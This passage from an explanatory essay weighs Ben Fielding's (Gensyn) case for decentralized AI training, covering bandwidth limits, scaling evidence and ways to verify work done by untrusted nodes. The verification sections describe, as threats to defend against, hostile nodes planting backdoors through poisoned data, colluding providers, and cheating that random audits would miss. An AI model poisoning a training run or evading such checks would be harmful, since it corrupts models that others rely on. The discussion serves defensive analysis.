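# Objections to Ben Fielding's case for decentralized AI training: scale, verification and oversight

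## What Fielding proposes and how such training works

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers owned by many parties, with no central body in control. Ben Fielding, co-founder and chief executive of the machine-learning company Gensyn, argues that AI should develop this way. Anyone with suitable hardware, from a laptop to a data center, could join a network and contribute to training, and software would check the work. Today, a few large companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models, in very large data centers.

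Critics dispute the idea for several reasons. Ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center, so it is unclear how large a model such a network could train. A network that pays strangers for computing also gives them a reason to fake the work. People who work on AI policy worry that if nobody owns a network, a government would have no one to order to stop the training.

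### Fielding's argument

Fielding's interest began with a shortage of equipment. CoinDesk's *Ben Fielding* (2025), an April interview, describes how he started his doctorate at Northumbria University in 2015 with a loud machine crammed under his desk, full of early GPUs, graphics chips that also suit AI training. He studied neural architecture search, in which software tests many possible structures for a neural network to find the one that performs best on a task. This takes a lot of computing. Google was doing similar research with thousands of GPUs, and Fielding told CoinDesk, "I had lots of proposals, but I couldn't run them."

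He later met Harry Grieve, whose background is in applied econometrics, at Entrepreneur First, a London program that brings would-be founders together and invests in them. They founded Gensyn in 2020.

Fielding told CoinDesk that scarce resources, above all computing, protect the big AI companies from competition, and that the right software could open those resources to everyone. He also made a moral claim, that people "should have the right to build machine learning technologies." Someone could accept that right but doubt that software can deliver it, or accept that the software would work but deny that the right extends to every model, however dangerous.

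Fielding also presents decentralized training as a remedy for bias. In Epicenter's *Ben Fielding & Harry Grieve*, a podcast episode from late 2022, he said that people who build on a company's pre-trained model inherit any bias from its private data. He proposed letting everyone help design and train shared base models, which would then reflect the biases of the world's population instead of those of one company in California. That seems optimistic, because a network open to everyone may not attract a representative sample of humanity, and its participants may not choose representative data.

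In Sunny's *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*, Grieve said that Gensyn wanted to give everyone the access to computing that owners of large clusters have, and that no "centralized entity" should be able to control it or turn it off. The transcript has visible errors, so its general sense is more reliable than its exact words. In context, Grieve was thinking of users whom a supplier might cut off. He also said that he and Fielding both valued free speech and worried about censorship, and he mentioned Edward Snowden's revelations about state surveillance. This aim matters most for the later argument about oversight, because a network that protects users from a supplier would also protect a reckless developer from a regulator.

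### Three components and an arbiter

Fielding told CoinDesk that Gensyn's infrastructure has three parts. The execution part is a compiler and software libraries that make a model run the same way on any supported device. This is difficult because computers round their results, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and that order varies between chips. Two machines can therefore run the same job correctly and return slightly different numbers.

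The communication part is a common standard for passing data between devices. Fielding compares it to TCP/IP, the rules that let any two computers on the internet exchange data.

Verification deals with trust when one person's laptop sends part of a job to another's, because the first owner can't see whether the second machine did the work or returned a made-up answer. Two firms would sign a contract, but Fielding wants to enforce the agreement automatically with mathematical proofs, random checks and financial incentives. Gensyn's *Infrastructure* now divides the system a little differently, into communication, identity and verification, but the substance is much the same.

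Fielding's proposal uses a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly under a shared rule for agreeing on each new entry, so that no single operator can rewrite it. In Sunny's transcript, Fielding says that he and Grieve were skeptical of the technology at first and assumed that an ordinary database would do. They changed their minds in stages. They wanted no limit on the number of suppliers, and a company that vetted every newcomer would eventually limit it. Without vetting, the network has to check the suppliers' results. Research on verifiable computation offers ways to do this, but they kept finding that they needed a trusted third party to judge the outcome. A blockchain let them replace that judge with the agreement of a large group.

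Gensyn's *Verde*, which introduces the company's verification system, similarly argues that an intermediary would have to repeat every task itself or keep a list of approved suppliers, and that neither approach scales far.

Fielding is right that a system with no one in charge needs something else to settle disputes and hold the payments. A blockchain can fill that role, but it doesn't by itself make a long training job easier to check. Fielding acknowledged in the same interview that proving a full training job on the chain would be impractical.

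### How a model is trained

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn an input into an output. Training sets their values. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

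new value = old value − (step size × gradient)

If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, one training step changes the parameter to 0.48. Training repeats this step many times for millions or billions of parameters. In the Epicenter interview, Fielding describes the process as moving through a bumpy landscape, where height represents error and the gradient shows which way is down.

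This work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A cluster running at one exaFLOPS, or 10^18 FLOPs per second, performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOPs in a day if it never pauses. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, the company's fullest case for decentralized training, puts the combined peak rate of the 20,000 chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 at 6.28 exaFLOPS.

No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers divide it. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each node (one participating computer or cluster) holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The nodes then synchronize by averaging their gradients and all applying the same update, which keeps the copies identical. If the shares are equal, the average is the gradient that one machine would have computed from all the data, so the result matches training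 in one place.

Decentralized training requires nodes to exchange a lot of data, so its speed depends on the connection's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before a message arrives. Gensyn gives the example of a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, each node has to share 2 gigabytes at every step. This takes at least 16 seconds on a connection of one gigabit per second, and the chips sit idle until the data arrives.

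A full copy of a larger model no longer fits on one chip. GPT-4 needed over 10 terabytes of memory in training, according to Gensyn. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy would fill at least 125 of them. Developers therefore split the model itself. They can give successive layers to different chips, each of which passes its results to the next, or split individual layers, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly. This is why data centers use special high-speed links and place the chips that exchange the most data closest together.

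*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses round numbers to illustrate data parallelism over the public internet. In its example, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronization takes 60 seconds. A node that synchronizes after every batch spends 4 of every 64 seconds processing data, or 6.25% of its time. If it synchronizes only after every 500 batches, it processes data for about 33 minutes between synchronizations, and the share rises above 97%.

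Simply waiting longer between exchanges would spoil the training, because the copies drift apart as each trains on different data. DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, addresses this with two update rules. One adjusts each copy locally for hundreds of steps. The other uses the copies' accumulated changes to adjust the shared model, from which every node then starts again. The 97% figure measures how busy the chips are. It doesn't measure whether the model learns as much from each FLOP or whether it fits on the participants' machines, and most of the argument about scale concerns those two questions.

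### Distributed or decentralized

Methods like DiLoCo serve two quite different groups, and policy discussion often treats them as one. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed training" for training across several distant sites under one coordinating body, usually a large company, and "decentralized training" for training on computers that a community provides, with no central coordinator.

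The motives also differ. Large companies spread their training across sites because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs in 2025 already drew well over 100 megawatts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained across more than one data center. The decentralized projects want to pool enough computing to rival those companies. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on GPUs on different continents.

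The line is less sharp in practice. A project can use many owners' machines and still synchronize the model through one server, or rely on one organization to assign tasks and monitor the nodes. As of July 2025, by the same account, no training protocol was fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for that. A company's success in training across several of its own sites is therefore weak evidence that a network of strangers could do the same, and even a successful run on strangers' machines may have had an organizer who could have stopped it.

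### What Gensyn has launched

Gensyn opened its public testnet, a trial version of its blockchain network, in March 2025, according to Gensyn's *Overview*. The main training application was RL Swarm, in which participants' models learned from one another during post-training, the stage that refines a model after its first and largest round of training. Two smaller applications trained models on people's interactions with a Minecraft game and a coding assistant.

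None of these is still active as an official product. Gensyn has paused RL Swarm and every node it hosted, and has retired the other two to concentrate on a product called Delphi. *Welcome*, Gensyn's current developer documentation, states that no official swarms are running. The pause shows how much of the activity ran through the company, but it doesn't prove that a central body can switch off everything built on the software, because the testnet page still invites researchers to set up their own swarms.

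Gensyn calls Delphi an information market. People trade on the outcome of future events, so the price approximates a probability, and an AI model settles the result, a task another platform would give its own staff. Gensyn's *machines that predict the future* dates Delphi's introduction to December 8, 2025 and its full launch to April 22, 2026. *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), by Binance, an exchange that lists Gensyn's token, says the main network also started on April 22 and the token, the network's digital currency, on April 29. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* conflicts with the April 22 date for the network, since it quotes Fielding as saying at the launch that the main network was still weeks away. Delphi charges a 0.5% fee on trades, which goes toward buying the token and destroying part of what it buys.

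Settling a market requires running a finished model, which is a much smaller job than training one, so Delphi's success or failure will be little evidence for or against Fielding's thesis. Gensyn's recent work on training has focused on checking it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which Fielding and Grieve co-authored, presents a model released with its data, code and intermediate versions, so that outsiders can exactly reproduce any step of the training on a mix of ordinary hardware. According to Gensyn's *News*, a larger model, open-8b, is in training.

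### The questions to be judged

Few of the objections to decentralized training mention Fielding. A review by the research group Epoch AI, which is relevant to how far such training can scale, discusses other projects. Kryś and colleagues mention Gensyn only in a list of funded start-ups, with $43 million in funding, and take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad. Their concerns apply to Fielding's proposal because it shares features with the rest of the field, but how far they apply depends on how closely Gensyn's design matches the networks they describe.

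How much of the proposal holds up depends first on whether training over the internet can reach the scale of frontier models, and whether a network can check strangers' work with little enough overhead to be worth using. If both are possible, the remaining question is whether such networks would weaken the means governments and developers use to oversee AI.

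## Can training over the internet reach frontier scale?

The most complete public answer is Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025), a review that draws on more than 100 papers. It concludes that developers can probably work around slow connections, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the largest companies this decade.

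### The bandwidth problem

Epoch starts with a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process, in batches of up to 63 million. That makes about 235,000 updates. Suppose the nodes exchange full gradients after every batch, at 32 bits per parameter, and double the volume because each node both sends and receives. One exchange then takes

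2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. Repeating it 235,000 times takes about 5,000 years.

Almost all of that is transfer time. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the same formula gives about 10,700 seconds per exchange, or three hours. A round trip over the internet typically takes between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a second. Even if an exchange needed a hundred round trips of 0.1 seconds each, latency would add only ten seconds. The useful remedies are therefore to send less data or to send it less often.

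Latency matters more when the model is split across nodes, because each node has to wait for the previous one's results. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the start-up Pluralis that divides a model into seven stages. Every small batch crosses six boundaries on the way forward and six on the way back. At 0.1 seconds per crossing, it spends at least 1.2 seconds in transit, however little data it carries. A crossing inside a data center takes a few millionths of a second. The usual way to hide the delay is to keep several batches moving at once, so a chip can work on one while another is in transit.

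### Sending less data, less often

DiLoCo reduces how often nodes need to synchronize by letting them work alone for many steps at a time. According to Epoch AI, its inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. They tested it on models of up to 400 million parameters, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion.

Nodes can compress the data they exchange by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. Each node stores whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

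In Epoch's example, 500 steps between exchanges would cut the time from 5,000 years to 10, and 4-bit numbers would cut it further, to about 15 months. Nodes can also reduce the remaining delay by transferring one part of the model while they train the rest. The time estimates are rough. Nobody has shown that these settings work together on a model of that size, and every node would still need enough memory for a full copy. Still, the estimates explain why Epoch doesn't regard bandwidth as the decisive obstacle.

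A large model would still need much better connections than most homes have. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated DiLoCo on a 671-billion-parameter model with 300 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo needed 1.7 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time and 28.1 to keep them busy 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second to keep them busy half the time.

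Splitting the model across nodes means that no node needs a full copy. Communication also takes up a smaller share of the work as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data passed between stages. Pluralis compresses that data by a factor of about 100.

### The largest runs so far

Three published runs show the scale these methods have reached. The training compute totals below use the standard approximation of six FLOPs per parameter per token.

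| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOPs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes at once, each with 8 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 nodes per round, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed nodes over 40 days, mostly consumer GPUs |

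INTELLECT-1 combined DiLoCo with 8-bit compression. Its nodes trained independently for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then synchronized for what Epoch rounds to 7 minutes. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a median synchronization time of 103 seconds among nodes in the United States and 469 seconds across three continents. The chips were therefore busy 83% of the time in the worldwide setup. Training continued when nodes occasionally left, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

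Covenant-72B did better with a model seven times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each round had 20 minutes of work followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. But their compression settings imply that each node uploads about 2 gigabytes per round, which would take more than two minutes at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second, rather than the reported 70 seconds. The actual connections may have been faster, so the run is weak evidence about what a slow link can support.

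The resulting model was respectable, though not by the standards of 2026. Its scores were close to those of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as many tokens. It did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (80.6% against 84.3%). LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet didn't ruin the model.

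Each Covenant node was a server with eight Nvidia data-center chips, far more powerful than the laptops Fielding envisions joining in. Pluralis-8B comes closer to his vision. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run, which processed 63% as many tokens as a data-center setup with the same nominal computing power. It used about one-eighteenth as much total computing as Covenant. Both projects accepted strangers' machines, which adds the work of checking their results.

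### The price of adding nodes

Training can be inefficient even when the chips stay busy. In DiLoCo, copies of the model drift apart as they train, and averaging them gives a slightly worse update than the gradient one machine would have computed. Based on experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that training on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much computation as training on one to produce the same model.

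Epoch then extends this to 10,000 nodes. If the penalty grows as a fixed power of the number of nodes, the power k follows from the measurement at eight:

8^k = 1.5, so k = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.195

10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 nodes would therefore need about six times the computation of a data center. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at eight nodes and mostly used models with no more than 2.4 billion parameters. It is also sensitive to the choice of curve. Charles and colleagues fitted the model's error as proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. In their experiments computation grows with the square of N, so it must increase by a factor of M^0.24 to offset the node term. That factor is 1.6 at eight nodes and about 9 at 10,000.

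The true penalty could be smaller for big models. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's error was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for a model with 35 million parameters, and only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. But thousands of nodes would make batches far larger, and experiments with eight can't show the effect. Each Covenant node processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so 10,000 such nodes would process 3.9 billion. Beyond a certain batch size, extra data in each step teaches the model very little. In a separate study of data centers, Epoch put that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens, even for a training run far larger than any so far. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, but nobody knows whether it tolerates batches that large.

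A project can avoid much of this penalty by using a few powerful nodes, as Covenant did. But it then depends on people who own servers, and laptops contribute little.

### Gathering enough hardware

A sixfold penalty would matter less if decentralized projects had computing power to spare. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, about 1,000 times less than its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest model at the time. The computing used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, though Epoch estimates five and a half.

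Epoch judges whether such growth could last by looking at how much computing earlier networks attracted. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins on their home computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOPs per second in 2020. Over 100 days, that rate would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes the network could sustain its peak and waste no computing.

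Bitcoin's payments to miners have attracted equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch estimates that the same sum would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOPs. The comparison is only about money, because mining machines can't be used for training. Epoch concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because little is known about whether people would invest in AI networks as they did in Bitcoin.

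The growth of decentralized training runs has slowed since Epoch's review. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave for 2025, and Pluralis-8B is much smaller. One slow year isn't enough to show that a five-year trend has changed, but Epoch's forecast that decentralized training won't catch up with the frontier this decade still looks right.

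### Large companies can spread out too

Any method that helps strangers train a model together may also help a company with several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a single 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, which about 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would connect. Each batch would take about five seconds to compute, and the sites could then exchange full gradients in under a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

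A company with connections like these doesn't need DiLoCo. If it has to use slower ones, it can use DiLoCo as well as anyone else, and Google is still improving the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version from Google DeepMind and Google Research. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training in a single data center.

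Fielding is right that finding power, cooling and land for ever larger sites is difficult. But a company can build several smaller sites instead, so the difficulty isn't a reason to train on a network of strangers' computers.

### Fielding's reply

Fielding argued for horizontal scaling on The Delphi Podcast, in an episode recorded a few weeks after Gensyn released RL Swarm. Horizontal scaling redesigns the work so that many separate machines can share it, while vertical scaling makes one system bigger. He argues that vertical scaling is usually the fastest way to start, but that eventually each further gain costs more, and that AI has already reached that point. He thinks companies keep building larger clusters mainly to win users with the newest model, which he calls "mostly a marketing reason."

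He also concedes that a centralized system is "always going to be the most efficient way" to pretrain on data that someone has already collected. But after pretraining, he expects models to learn continually from new data that originates on people's devices, and he sees no sense in sending all of it to one place. He thinks critics who complain about the communication overhead of decentralized training forget the resources already spent on gathering the data.

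Collecting text for training requires moving relatively little data. At roughly four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's training data comes to about 60 terabytes, which someone has to collect only once. A single uncompressed exchange of the model's gradients moves about 5.4 terabytes for each node, so one node would move more than 60 terabytes in a dozen exchanges. Fielding's point is stronger for video, or for private data that people would refuse to hand over.

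Fielding's reply mostly uses "scale" in a different sense. Epoch asks how much computing can go into a single model, while Fielding is talking about how much machine learning could take place across all the world's devices. That total might be enormous even if no single model came near the frontier. His reply doesn't show that a network could train a rival to the big companies' best models, though he may be right that AI is heading toward machine learning spread across many devices.

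Fielding has another answer, since he presents Gensyn as a software layer that a data center with 100,000 H100s could join as easily as a MacBook. A few participants of that size would solve the hardware problem, but they would also bring back much of the concentration he objects to.

Gensyn's research takes the same approach. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a method similar to RL Swarm's, in which each node answers a set of questions, shares its answers as text, and trains its own model on a mix of its own and other nodes' answers. Text takes very little bandwidth, so the communication problem nearly disappears. But this produces separate models, each no bigger than its owner's machine can train.

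Two other Gensyn papers do address training a single large model. *NoLoCo* (2025) removes the step in which all nodes synchronize at once, and reports training up to four times faster than with DiLoCo. *SkipPipe* (2025) lets batches skip some stages of a split model and run others out of order. Both reduce communication overhead, the part of the problem that Epoch already considers solvable.

### Could payment attract more computing than the big companies have?

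*GPT@home*, a Gensyn report that appears to date from 2024, acknowledges that decentralized training methods had mostly stopped at models with one or two billion parameters. But it notes that Bitcoin uses about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a hundred times as much as the largest AI clusters companies were then planning. It predicts that networks that pay their contributors will remain several times larger than AI data centers.

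Long (2024) makes a similar argument for Pluralis in *Decentralized Training Looms*. He accepts that a swarm of small machines may be less efficient but thinks this hardly matters. He argues that users flock to the best model, so a network can tolerate some waste if it can assemble far more computing power than any company can. He also expects small, specialized models to sustain a network until it is large enough for a bigger training run.

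Later results support Long on bandwidth. He was defending results with 1.3 billion parameters, and Pluralis has since trained a model more than six times as large on mostly consumer hardware. The argument about Bitcoin is weaker because it compares electricity use, and AI equipment costs far more per watt than Bitcoin mining equipment. Bitcoin uses 150 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 17 gigawatts. By Epoch's figures, a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $24 billion for the buildings and servers, so the $30 billion invested in Bitcoin mining would buy little more than one gigawatt. Companies are already planning single sites of that size.

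The evidence that large models can be trained over the internet comes from Gensyn's competitors. Gensyn appears to have published no pretraining run over its own network comparable in scale to Covenant-72B or even INTELLECT-1. RL Swarm was limited to post-training, and OPEN-1B, the company's main released model, has about one billion parameters.

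## Can work done by strangers be checked at a bearable cost?

A paid node can save money by running half the training steps and returning a model that looks about right. A hostile node might do all the work but slip in data that gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. The customer can't tell from the finished model whether either has happened.

The obvious way to check a job is to repeat it on a second machine and compare the results, but rounding can make the results differ even when both machines do the job correctly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel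 threads, and different chips split it differently. Each training step starts from the results of the one before, so the differences grow. A checker who finds a mismatch can't tell whether cheating or rounding caused it.

### Fielding's first design

In the 2022 interview that Sunny transcribed, Fielding called a zero-knowledge proof of the entire computation the "simplest and most secure solution," but said the technology wasn't ready for whole training jobs. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed its stated rules, and anyone can check it quickly without learning anything about its private inputs.

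In the meantime he proposed combining several methods. The node doing the training would save snapshots of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and others would audit them at random. Participants would put up a deposit, or stake, which they would lose if caught cheating. Because checkers who never find errors may stop looking, verifiers would occasionally plant one, and "whistleblowers" would earn a reward for spotting it.

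The checkpoints came from an academic method called proof-of-learning, which assumes that faking a realistic series of checkpoints is as hard as producing one by training. Fielding conceded that the paper had "some issues and flaws." The 2025 Verde paper, which he co-wrote at Gensyn, criticizes the method more strongly. It says that verifiers rerun only the stretches where the parameters changed most, that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks, and that such methods are perhaps suitable only for low-value jobs.

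It also rules out zero-knowledge proofs for most purposes, because producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. For a network with 125 million parameters, it gives proving times of over a minute for one pass of inference (running a finished model) and about 15 minutes for one training step.

### How Verde settles a dispute

Verde uses refereed delegation, an older idea from cryptography. The client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. If two computations start from the same point and end differently, their results must first differ at some operation, and the referee only has to check that one.

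1. The client fixes the model, its starting values, the data and the settings. Each provider runs the whole job and submits a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the providers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the stretch of training where they first diverge. The providers rerun that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
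3. The providers then send a hash for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's model. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee traces those back through the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes the operation.

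For example, in a job of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints at each level, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20 and the third to one. Each provider reruns 421 steps in total, or about 5% of the job.

The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. If all of them cheat and disagree, the referee still accepts one of the wrong answers. If they all submit the same wrong answer, no dispute arises, so the referee doesn't catch the error.

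All of this depends on honest providers getting identical results, which RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, is designed to ensure. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets a chip calculate different entries at the same time but makes it add the terms within each entry in a fixed order. It also has to remove other differences between chips. For example, Donaghy and colleagues write that Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes Nvidia's chips do the same. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, by Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues including Fielding, won a Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

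### What exact checking costs

The Verde paper compares RepOps with PyTorch, the standard software for training, running Nvidia's optimized code. The extra time varies a great deal with the model and the chip:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
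| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

For large matrix multiplications alone, Gensyn measured an overhead of about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a consumer card. For small matrices, 256 numbers wide, the overhead is around 200%. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of less than 30%, which doesn't fit these measurements.

The bookkeeping takes comparatively few resources. Hashing a full checkpoint on a computer with an Apple M3 chip took under a second for DistilBERT, about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and about 15 seconds for Llama-8B. With 20 checkpoints per level, a dispute makes each provider rerun under 6% of the job, and storing the parameters of Llama-8B takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the rerun falls below 1.1% but storage rises to a few terabytes. Providers also need the optimizer's data to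 restart training. That data is twice as large as the parameters, so the total storage needed is about three times these figures. For the referee, checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

Running the job more than once adds a separate and usually larger cost. Two providers training Llama-1B with RepOps would use 2 × 1.67 ≈ 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run on A100s, and 2 × 4.74 ≈ 9.5 times on T4s. If both providers charge for their time, the client saves money only if the network sells A100 time at less than 30% of the usual price.

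These measurements come from single GPUs using 32-bit numbers, whereas large models train on many GPUs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster. OPEN-1B is a better test because it trained on 48 H100s with RepOps throughout. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with optimized PyTorch. On six servers, PyTorch processed 1.136 million tokens per second, while the 8-bit version of RepOps processed 217,500.

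That comparison leaves out hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the rate fell to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The baseline also used 16-bit numbers. When RepOps used them too, it was 8.8 times slower on six servers and 12.2 times slower on one, even without hashing. Gensyn chose 8-bit training to reduce the gap, giving up some accuracy. Better engineering could remove part of the slowdown, and Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPU. But OPEN-1B is a small model that trained in one cloud cluster, so nobody has measured how much exact checking would slow training over the internet.

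### Auditing a sample

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a way to check a job without running all of it twice. One provider does the whole job and saves checkpoints. The blockchain then picks an interval between two checkpoints at random, and a verifier reruns only that part. The penalty for cheating has to be far larger than the payment for the job.

How much larger depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a node gains g by cheating, an audit catches it with probability p, and it then loses a stake S instead of keeping the gain. Cheating loses money on average if

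p × S > (1 − p) × g, so S > g(1 − p)/p

For example, if g is $100, S must exceed $100 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = $1,900 when p is 5%, and $9,900 when p is 1%.

Sampling works well against providers who skip most of the job, because almost any audit will catch them and p is therefore high. But a node that tampers with one interval in 100 faces only a 1% risk from a single audit, and it may profit from something other than its pay. If a backdoor in somebody else's model is worth $100,000 to an attacker and the chance of detection is 5%, the stake must exceed $1.9 million to deter the attack. Large stakes would also keep out the laptop owners whom Fielding wants to include, since few of them would lock up thousands of dollars to earn a few. Sampling can therefore make routine work cheap to check, but the client gives up Verde's guarantee and has to assume that providers are rational and want only the payment.

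### Collusion, the judge and the data

Repeating the job protects the client only if the providers are independent, but one person can register many nodes under different names. If an attacker controls 20% of a network and the software assigns two providers at random, the attacker gets both places in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of jobs. A third provider reduces that to 0.8%, but the client must pay for another full run. The Verde paper acknowledges the problem and calls for a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a point of failure, such as the same data center.

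Another difficulty is who or what should act as referee. Fielding wanted a blockchain so that no single party had to judge disputes. In 2022 he hoped that Gensyn's own chain could perform operations as large as a matrix multiplication. But the Verde paper leaves it to future work to run the referee on Ethereum's virtual machine, which has no built-in support for floating-point numbers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider Verde "not directly suitable for smart contracts," the programs that run on a blockchain, because its referee has to hold the whole program and compute large operations. A client can act as referee instead, which protects the client, but a provider waiting to be paid may want a more neutral judge.

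Even perfect verification of the computation doesn't ensure that the data is good. Gensyn acknowledges this, comparing Verde to a signature on a check, which doesn't guarantee that the check will clear. OPEN-1B's audit can show that training used exactly the published data, so it would reveal an undisclosed addition. But the published data contains 332 million documents, mostly from the web. Someone still has to search them for poisoned documents, a few of which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

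Refereed delegation is also hard to use if, as Fielding expects, models learn from data on people's own devices. A second provider can't repeat a job without the same data, and the Verde referee needs access to it too, so the work can be checked this way only if the owner hands over the private data.

### Cheaper ways to check training

Trusted hardware is one alternative. Some chips have a sealed area that runs a program and signs the result, which makes checking very fast. But most GPUs lack one, researchers have found vulnerabilities in early versions, and the customer has to trust the manufacturer. Grieve rejected trusted hardware in 2022 because it would make the network depend on particular companies' chips.

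Two papers from 2026 describe checks on training with much less overhead. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have a program on the trainer's machine record a compact fingerprint of the model at every step and replay a random 1% of the steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It almost always detected data tampering on the scale that effective poisoning requires. The weak point is the recording program, because a cheating trainer would control the machine it runs on. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That may be enough for researchers who want to certify their results, but a stranger with money at stake has more reason to reverse-engineer the program.

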